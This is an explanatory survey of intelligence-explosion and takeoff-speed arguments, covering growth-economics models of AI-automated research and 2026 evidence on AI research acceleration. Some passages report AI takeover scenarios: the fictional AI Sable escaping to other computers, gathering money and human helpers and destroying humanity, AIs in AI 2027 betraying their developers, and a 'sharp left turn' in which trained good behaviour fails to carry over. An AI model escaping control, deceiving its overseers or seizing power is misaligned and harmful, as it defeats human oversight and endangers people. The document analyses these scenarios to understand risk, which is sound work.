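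The strength of this evidence depends on the measuring scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had conceded in 2010 that for almost any scale on which his argument works, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. An explosion requires that more capable systems get more research done, which neither Elo points nor transistor counts measure directly.

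Thorstad has four other reasons for doubt. He holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Finally, growth meets physical limits, such as the heat a chip can withstand and the size of an atom.

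These are reasonable grounds for rejecting any claim that rapid growth will continue without interruption, but they are weaker against more modest claims. If research could speed up at most tenfold, a decade's work would still fit into a year, and the limit would rise to a hundredfold if only 1% of the work stayed slow. Thorstad remarks that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and he considers exponential growth often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But machines a thousand times as intelligent as people would leave human intelligence "far behind", which is all that Good claimed, and twenty years fits Chalmers's "within decades".

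Thorstad argues that new ideas get harder to find because of the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the difficulty. He is right, but the number of researchers matters too. Twice as many computers can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is smarter. Research effort would then rise with the stock of hardware, and for some time it could grow faster than the difficulty. This is the best reply to Thorstad, but accepting it means giving up much of the single-machine picture, because the explosion would need chip factories and a growing population of machines, much like the one Solomonoff described in 1985.

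### From a fast takeoff to a single ruler

Below his diagram of the takeoff, Bostrom asked, as a separate question, what fraction of the world economy would take part. He based his answer on a further argument that uses the length of the takeoff as a premise.

Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the gaps between competing projects. In past races to build atomic bombs and rockets, the second country often finished years after the first. As in Yudkowsky's forecast, the leader finishes alone only if the takeoff is short compared with that gap, so in a moderate takeoff it might or might not finish alone. A project that does may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. If it uses that advantage to stop its rivals, the result is a singleton. Bostrom thought this likely unless projects had joined forces beforehand.

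The last step needs its own defence, because the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. Bostrom argued that uncertainty, the cost of a takeover and the difficulty of coordinating many people restrain human leaders more than they would restrain a superintelligence. That is plausible for an AI acting on its own goals, but less convincing if people still control the AI, as in Tegmark's story, because they would have some of the same doubts as the leaders of 1945.

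This argument relies mainly on a comparison with bombs and rockets, which may be a bad guide. Bombs and rockets came from secret government programmes that had to build large physical plants. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, while someone who steals a finished AI needs only computers to run it. Thorstad's objections also matter here because, as he notes, a slower takeoff gives other projects more time to compete and everyone else more time to react.

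### Hanson's blacksmith

Hanson read the book in 2014 and wrote that, like Yudkowsky's earlier argument, it did not explain how one small project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks.

Hanson started from Bostrom's diagram, in which the lines for one person and for all of humanity are flat and the system's curve climbs steeply through both. Bostrom had fixed the two lines at their 2014 levels to serve as yardsticks, but Hanson took them to mean that the project shares nothing with the world and that nobody else's tools improve much in the meantime. To overtake everyone in that picture, the project must become better at improving software than the rest of the world combined. Hanson asked what would give it that advantage when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can. If better software makes it easier to write more software, that should help people outside the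 project nearly as much as people inside it.

Hanson still expected ability to depend on thousands of good parts, just as industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. He compared Bostrom's reader to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square, commanding everyone to bow down.

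The blacksmith comparison is a fair warning against mistaking a word for a thing, but it proves less about software because software, unlike a steelworks, can be copied quickly. Bostrom's supporters could also say that one general method might improve thousands of parts at once. Hanson replied that in his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended twenty years earlier, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference. That experience now looks dated, because newer systems learn most of their abilities from one training process. But these systems are too expensive for a small project to train, so they don't save the case for the small project.

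The reading group's guide started from a more sympathetic view of Bostrom but reached a similar verdict. It sets out his case in ten steps, and its writer did not think the argument held. The doubtful step is the claim that rapid progress just before the crossover will be explosive, or else that the crossover is close. The guide compares two imaginary projects that both start at a tenth of the size of the world and grow at the same initial pace. The one that makes all its own improvements takes off quickly, while the one that gets most of its improvements from outside does not reach the crossover until it is as large as the rest of the world. Real projects begin much more like the second, so Bostrom needed to explain how they would stop depending on outside improvements.

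Hanson's objection is strong against a small, isolated team, but it weakens as a project's share of the world's AI research grows. A company doing a third of that research would not need to be thousands of times as productive as everyone else to get ahead of them.

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy run by "ems", his name for brain emulations. Ems are roughly as intelligent as the people they copy, but many run much faster. Most descend from a few hundred very productive people, because employers copy the best workers. The economy doubles about every month. The book keeps the growth model Hanson wrote in 1998, including its falling wages, and adds detail about cities, jobs and social customs. In this future, no single machine improves itself far beyond the rest, and nobody rules the world.

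The book assumes this competitive world more than it argues for it. Hanson based his economy-wide account on ems, the technology for which he found a sudden lead easiest to believe. In his 2014 reply to Bostrom, he had admitted that he could at least see a plausible story of sudden gain for ems, because an emulation that almost works is of little use. The first team to get one working would go quickly from having almost nothing to having workers it could copy at will.

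## Economists' models of AI that does research, 2017 to 2026

In the main case of Hanson's 1998 growth paper, machine workers did nothing to speed up research. Two decades later, economists began to model machines that did. The best-known early work is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Aghion, Jones and Jones. It credits Good and Vinge with the possibility of "a self-improving AI", though Good's machines mostly designed other machines. Three of its four examples of runaway growth describe an economy that invests part of its income in machines, not a machine that improves itself. In some of these examples, the machines also do the research.

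### When output can buy researchers

The models start from an idea production function, an equation for how fast new ideas arrive. An "idea" here is anything that lets the same people and equipment produce more, such as a chip design or a better algorithm. A common version is:

A′ = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much a worker can produce with them, and A′ is how fast it grows.
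- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ measures how well research divides among more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many find ideas twice as fast. If λ is ½, they are only 41% faster.
- β measures how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.
- c is a constant.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × R^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth then requires the number of researchers to keep rising, and a richer economy doesn't automatically have more people.

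It can, however, buy more machines. Suppose that L people make all the goods, so that output is A × L, and that machines do all the research. Each year a share s of output pays for new machine researchers, K, which never wear out:

K′ = s × A × L

A′ = c × K^λ × A^(1 − β)

More ideas raise output, the extra output buys more machine researchers, and they find more ideas. The borderline between this loop speeding up and slowing down is the case in which everything grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of K is sL × A/K, which is constant only if A and K grow at the same rate. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which is constant only if λ equals β.

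So growth keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β, because the benefit of extra researchers then outweighs the rising difficulty of research. If λ is less than β, growth slows. In the table, λ is 1 and every case starts at 2% growth a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the number of machine researchers is assumed to rise in proportion to A.

| Who does the research | β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
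|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| Machines | 0.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years |
| A fixed number of people | 1.25 | 55 years | 131 years | 312 years |
| Machines | 1.25 | 38 years | 45 years | 54 years |

With β at 0.5, machine researchers turn slowing growth into an explosion that reaches infinity after 100 years. With β at 1.25 they help a great deal, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. (If growth started at 20% a year, every figure would be a tenth as long.)

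Good left out this condition when he went from "could design even better machines" to an intelligence explosion. It doesn't require any machine to be smarter than a person or to change itself. The researchers could be ten million identical programs with the ability of an average graduate student, working for thousands of employers.

### Tasks that resist automation

Aghion and colleagues distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is always finite. In Type II, output reaches infinity on a definite date, as in the second row of the table.

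Machines can cause a Type I explosion without doing any research. Suppose machines make all the goods, each produces goods worth a quarter of its cost every year, and their owners reinvest a fifth of that output in more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year. If technology also improves by 2% a year, output grows by 7% a year at first. After 35 years the machines are twice as productive and output grows by 12% a year, and after 70 years it grows by 22% a year.

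A Type II explosion also doesn't always require machines to do everything. If human and machine contributions multiply, as in Hanson's equation, and β is 0.5, machines need to do only a little over a third of the tasks in both production and research. If β is 1, they have to do more than half. In a later margin note, Charles Jones wrote that the last step of the original proof was wrong and credited the economist Phil Trammell with a correct one, and ChatGPT has since produced another.

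This result depends on how well plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose half of research consists of tasks that machines do and half of tasks that only people can do, and research output starts at 1. The human half stays the same while the machine half grows:

| How the two halves combine | Output when machines do 100 times as much | Output when machines do a million times as much |
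|---|---|---|
| Each can fully replace the other | 50.5 | 500,000 |
| They multiply (elasticity of 1) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Each is a weak link (elasticity of ½) | 1.98 | 2 |

Aghion and colleagues thought an elasticity below 1 was the natural case. They connected it with the "cost disease" the economist William Baumol described in 1967. As farming became far more productive, food got cheap and farming's share of the economy shrank, while the share taken up by services that were hard to improve grew. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

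Bottleneck tasks slow growth less if machines keep taking them over. If machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks still done by people each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth can stay exponential. In one simulation of goods production, machines eventually do almost every task, but workers still earn about two-thirds of national income because the few tasks they still do are essential.

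The paper also has an equation for the AI of the familiar story, "a unit of AI working to improve itself". It is Sandberg's equation with an exponent above 1, applied only to cognitive ability, so intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But if production also requires physical work that the AI can't improve, even infinite intelligence might raise output only modestly. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 100 billion times as fast, but power plants, which are limited by thermodynamics, have improved only a little, and economic growth has not sped up.

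The history of computing is a good reason not to extrapolate from one fast-improving input, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could do all cognitive work. Arithmetic was a small part of the work people did, and such an AI would remove many more weak links. Even where physics limits efficiency, people can still increase quantity, for example by building ten power plants if they can't make one much better.

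The difficulty of finding ideas, β, has at least two causes, and AI might affect them differently. One is that human researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field. An AI might hold much more of that knowledge at once. The other is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Aghion and colleagues compared this to fishing in a pond, where AI may be better at catching fish but doesn't change which fish are there.

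### Growth above 30% a year

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At 30%, about ten times the present rate, output would double every 2.6 years. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know whether economics gave it a reason to dismiss forecasts of advanced AI this century.

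Davidson's main argument is historical. He attributes thousands of years of growth to the loop in Kremer's model, in which new ideas increased the food supply, more food supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. World growth rose from about 0.03% to 0.3% a year over thousands of years, then to 3% within a few hundred. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Since about 1900, income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson argues that AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the loop, because extra output would produce more machines instead of more people.

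Davidson cited Kremer's comparison of five regions that were isolated from each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, as the loop would predict. Five regions is a small sample, and Davidson also noted evidence for the rival view that growth jumped once, around the industrial revolution. Even on that view, anyone who rules out another jump has to explain why the first one happened.

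Davidson also noted that more than a century of steady growth is hard to explain. In most models that try, growth stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value, as λ and β must be equal above. He gave about 75% probability to explanations in which a growing number of researchers offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Under these explanations, growth could explode if AI replaces researchers, but should slow if it does not and population growth slows. He considered stagnation as plausible as an explosion.

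In the best survey Davidson found, all the economists thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. He objected that the survey had shown them only twentieth-century data and hadn't mentioned AI. That is a fair reason to discount their answers, but we don't know what they would have said if asked about AI.

Davidson's argument is strongest as a conditional. If capital can replace labour almost everywhere, a wide range of ordinary growth models produce explosive growth, including models that economists built to explain steady growth. The disagreement is then mostly about whether capital can replace labour that widely.

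### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, combined several strands of this literature in one framework. They distinguished AI that lets capital "self-replicate", by doing the work of production, from AI that lets it "self-improve", by doing research. The "self" in both terms is the economy's whole stock of machines, so it counts as self-replication when a robot builds a different robot in another company's factory.

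Their first version concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably both speed up growth and reduce workers' share of income. In the September 2025 revision, they were more definite about production, concluding that automating it alone would dramatically speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions. They were more cautious about research, concluding that automating it alone might not have that effect.

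The difference follows from the equations above. If machines can build machines, the stock of machines can grow quickly even without new ideas. If machines only do research, the result depends on whether λ exceeds β. The mechanism closest to Good's, in which machines improve the design of machines, is therefore less certain in economic terms than machines building machines, which needs factories, mines and power stations and so involves much of the economy.

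Natural resources would limit such growth, but perhaps not very soon. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. In their model, if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1% divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital. That is 1.5% a year when capital earns a third of income, and 20% a year if machines replace labour and capital earns 95%.

Trammell and Korinek gave no probability that any of this will happen. They referred readers to a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated about a 50% chance that growth rises at least tenfold if AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks arrives this century. Erdil and Besiroglu gave three reasons to expect such growth: AI workers restore increasing returns, their number can rise very quickly, and a burst of automation would itself raise output a lot. They weighed nine objections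 and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they took regulation and physical bottlenecks seriously enough to reject high confidence. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu discussed whether AI has to automate research at all to cause rapid growth, which Trammell and Korinek's analysis suggests it doesn't.

### Newer models and their estimates

These papers mostly took the pace of automation as given. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu had worked, released GATE, a simulation meant to explain that pace. In the model, spending on chips and algorithms determines what share of tasks machines can do. Automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to spend on more chips. Rapid expansion carries extra costs, so they spread their investment over time.

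Investors in the GATE model foresee the gains from automation, so under the standard settings they immediately spend far more on AI than real investors have. Either real investors doubt that full automation is coming, or the model makes automation too easy to profit from. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter started from actual spending and worked out what beliefs would justify it. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025. In the paper's model, the increase in investment projected through 2027 makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. This figure reflects the gain the firms are betting on, which may not happen.

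Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, studied research fields that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips let researchers run more software. In a second feedback loop, research raises economic output, which pays for more research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, the same economists explained that growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

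In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The simulation assumes this automation and counts the six years from it. Bottlenecks don't prevent the result if machines take over tasks fast enough, but Aghion and colleagues doubted that they would.

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history by dividing the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of research effort, because the two have that ratio on a steady path. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional test, under which an explosion is possible if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs to research. The test can mislead if a huge number of AI researchers would get in one another's way or have to wait for the same experiment, which extra researchers can't speed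 up.

The data are also poor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for the main stage of training small models, to tenfold, for the whole process. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort has grown at the same rate as chips, λ/β is between 0.34 and 1.9, a range that includes the threshold of 1.

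Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated more directly what it would take for AI progress to speed up by itself with the stock of chips held fixed. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimated the actual increase at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the feedback loop is about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be, though they thought it was getting stronger.

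The 9% is very rough, because engineers can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the calculation is useful for comparing loops. In the full version of the model, the research loop and the economic loops add up, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. If better algorithms contribute 0.6, revenue that buys more chips and data has to contribute more than 0.4. On these figures, the progress of a program that could only improve its own algorithms would slow down, but it might keep accelerating if paying customers funded more chips and data.

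They also showed how acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI helps improve only one. Once that one costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all the cost and progress slows again. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, reached a similar view of research in general (Jones 2025). The speed-up in any field depends on what share of the tasks AI performs, how well it performs them and how tight the remaining bottlenecks are.

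### What the economy shows in 2026

So far AI has affected the economy mainly through construction and share prices. American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, according to Furman (2026) in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that spending on the buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would make it larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railway or electrification booms.

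Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that data centre building had raised American GDP about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. Spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP.

These figures leave out any gain in productivity, which is what matters for an explosion. Furman believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also found small effects. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes older than generative AI, and that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

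Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that the economy is moving into the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In this theory, a new technology seems to do little at first because firms are reorganising around it, and the gains come later. The theory fits some earlier technologies, but a disappointing technology would look the same in its early years.

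Nearly all of these models imply that the effect so far should be small. In the first table, the machine economies with β at 0.5 and 1.25 have opposite futures, but after three years their output differs by only 0.14%, which ordinary revisions to GDP figures could hide. After 50 years, one is about 1.6 times as large as the other.

The models also describe an economy in which machines do all or most of the research, which has not happened yet. An explosion could even start without showing up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that the wider economy pays for improve much more slowly.

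Still, the figures are evidence against the view that AI has already transformed growth. If machines took over most research and growth did not change for years, that would be evidence against the explosive models too. Better evidence would come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues asked them to publish how they divide their research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

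### Who owns the ideas

Even perfect data on growth would not show who benefits. In most of these models, A is a single stock of ideas that the whole economy uses. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one factory can use a design without preventing another from using it, so doubling machines, workers and ideas more than doubles output. But a firm can keep a nonrival idea secret, and the equations usually have no term for secrecy.

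In Cunningham and colleagues' model, output can be either a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue, and the equations are the same. A company that sells better AI, earns more and buys more chips completes the economic loop by itself. This may be easier for a company than for a country, because one company's purchases needn't raise chip prices much. Runaway growth could therefore occur inside one company while GDP barely moved, or across a thousand companies using the same published methods.

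Secrecy would also slow research. If ten equal firms do the same research in secret, each has a tenth of the machines, so with λ at 1 its stock of ideas at first grows a tenth as fast as a shared stock would. Sharing benefits the economy as a whole but may not benefit a firm that is ahead.

In 2017, Aghion and colleagues speculated that AI might make it so easy to copy a product that inventors would stop taking out patents, which reveal how an invention works, and rely on trade secrets. They also thought poorer countries might be unable to afford the best machines and so fall further behind. Rapid copying would spread the gains, but the secrecy it encouraged would concentrate them.

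## One system, one company or many, 2018 to 2026

Hanson had asked how one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, doubted that anything would do so suddenly. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasted a "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with a "slow takeoff", a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely. Since acceleration inside a large firm counts as slow, he could be right about smooth progress even if nearly all of that progress ended up in one company.

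### The slightly worse version

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to build than the invention itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the economy and give its owners great military power. An AI that far surpasses people would appear in a world that weaker AIs had already sped up, and it would have only a small lead over them. He applied this to self-improvement too, expecting AIs that are mediocre at improving AI to come before AIs that are very good at it.

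Paul Christiano defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it is no surprise that they are bad at both. AI companies select for usefulness at every step and should find the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. The reply is strong if useful intermediate versions exist and enough competent people are looking for them.

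When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay online in September 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that the world searches so thoroughly. He also thought that regulation and other barriers would stop early AI from raising output much, so the economy might change little before very capable AI arrived. His first doubt is much weaker now that the largest technology firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. His point about output has held up better. World growth is still about 3%, and an intelligence explosion inside a company might be over before the economy had completed a four-year doubling. That would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even if progress inside the company had been smooth.

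Early in 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, and Yudkowsky's probability was only about twice Christiano's, so the result is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view of progress.

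In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave another reason to expect a jump. He thought that at some stage an AI's abilities would carry over to many new fields at once, while the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not. He called this a "sharp left turn". His argument concerns a single system but doesn't require that system to rewrite itself. If Christiano is right, weaker AIs should go through smaller versions of this change earlier, and developers could learn from them, but on Soares's view those earlier cases may teach developers little about the big one.

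Smooth progress can also be too fast to manage. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is continuous but still a bad place to ski. In the model it reviews, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

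### Improvement without a self

Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had criticised, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) whether the thing that improves has to be an agent. He objected to the usual picture of a superintelligent system as a mind pursuing its own goals. He suggested looking instead at how developers make AI systems, which is through research, and at what the systems do, which is perform tasks, or "services".

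AI research is a collection of tasks. One service might write training code, another might generate data, and a third might test the finished model. As developers automate more of these tasks, each improvement speeds up work on the next. Drexler (2019) called the result "recursive technology improvement" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop. No single system has to improve itself in this process, because a better testing service helps to produce a better coding service, and neither needs a goal beyond finishing its task.

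Drexler accepted that people would build agents. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing superintelligence*, he described them as useful products of a technology base that is not itself an agent. Many companies would share the gains if they could all buy the services, but a single company that owned all the services could keep the gains without owning anything like Yudkowsky's self-improving AI. On this account, the dangers come largely from what people do with very capable services and from the agents they choose to build.

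An obvious objection to Drexler's view is that customers may prefer one agent that handles a whole project to a set of services they have to combine themselves. Developers have moved some way towards such agents. A single trained model now writes code, analyses data and reviews papers, so Drexler's many services often come from the same model. But he described the research process well, since people in today's laboratories give tasks to AI agents and use the results to build the next model.

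### One AI in a world of builders

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the single-machine version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AIs without designing their goals, so a superintelligence would end up with drives that nobody chose and would use the Earth for its own purposes. In their example story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes to other computers and acquires money and human helpers. Sable eventually destroys humanity, including the people at Galvanic, and keeps all the gains for itself.

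The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has one winner, but the word "anyone" in the title implies many possible builders. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that nobody should run more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Such a low limit makes sense only if many groups might build a superintelligence. Their argument about goals doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. An AI with the wrong goals could improve over ten years and still be fatal if people kept giving it more power, though they would have more chances to notice the problem.

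*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, replaces the single machine with a workforce. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each model to help build the next. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each working at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they are equivalent to 15 million researchers at human speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because they share a limited number of chips for experiments.

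OpenBrain keeps most of the gains, but Chinese spies steal the weights of an earlier model, and a Chinese company with fewer chips stays close behind. In one ending, the race leads both sides to trust AIs that betray them, and everyone dies. In the other, people regain control of the AIs, but a small committee of officials and executives holds enormous power. The story of Sable leaves out this second danger, that a machine that obeys its owners can still let them rule everyone else.

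### The software loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the loop inside such a company in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for Forethought. They assumed that the stock of chips stayed fixed and that AI did all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress speeds up if r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is greater than 1. This ratio corresponds to λ/β in the economists' equations, which have the same threshold.

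The table gives the results if r never changes, research effort rises in step with software, and the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
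| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

In a second Forethought paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6 when the loop begins, with a central value of 1.2, and assumed that it falls as software approaches its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Because the range for r is so wide, these probabilities are loose estimates that don't warrant much confidence.

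Chips may also slow the loop more than r indicates, because extra researchers still have to wait for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but in another, in which experiments had to grow with the largest models, they hardly could. The data therefore fit both an intelligence explosion and a stall. More efficient algorithms let researchers run smaller experiments, but some discoveries might show up only at full scale.

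A software explosion could run inside one company's data centres, so it is the most likely of Forethought's three kinds of explosion to concentrate power. The other two also need chip makers and their suppliers, who would share in the gains. Davidson and two colleagues warned in another 2025 paper that a few leaders might use AI workers to stage a coup, because the leaders would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate.

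### Danger without a culprit

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose power to AI without any villain. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues.

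In this account, the whole range of AI products improves. The firms and governments that adopt them gain at first, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. The owners' incentives cause the problem, so making every AI honest and obedient wouldn't solve it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people would fail to react over what might be decades, while they could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the effects reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can pay for influence over the laws that might protect those people. That is a plausible reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it falls well short of showing that resistance would fail.

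Other researchers expect a group of AI agents to cross the threshold before any single machine does. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a "patchwork" of agents that delegate to one another and together can do what none can do alone. A laboratory that tested each agent separately would miss the group's abilities. They proposed running agents in controlled markets, where rules and reputations would limit harm.

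James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas included people in the group in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They expect the next explosion to look like a growing city of people and machines, and want institutions with checks and balances to govern it. Like Vinge's essay, the paper gives good reasons to think that groups can be very intelligent, but it says little about why each round of improvement should be faster than the last. Hanson's joke about a "city-ularity" points to this gap.

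### How much research AI does in 2026

All the faster scenarios depend on AI taking over AI research, and companies have begun to measure this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish, without help, the research tasks that staff give them. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

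The results vary greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. People still have to connect the tasks in a project. If a project needed ten tasks in a row and agents had an independent 46% chance of success at each, they would complete about one project in 2,400 without help. If a person repaired each failure, the same agents could save a lot of time.

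OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that is the most they would give up, they believe 60% of the team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The evaluator METR got a similar figure from benchmark results. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI, because this was not a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence.

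*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text, which they learn to do in a stage called pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, or "loss". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many such predictions, so a lower loss means better predictions.

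Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). From 2022 until early 2026, loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

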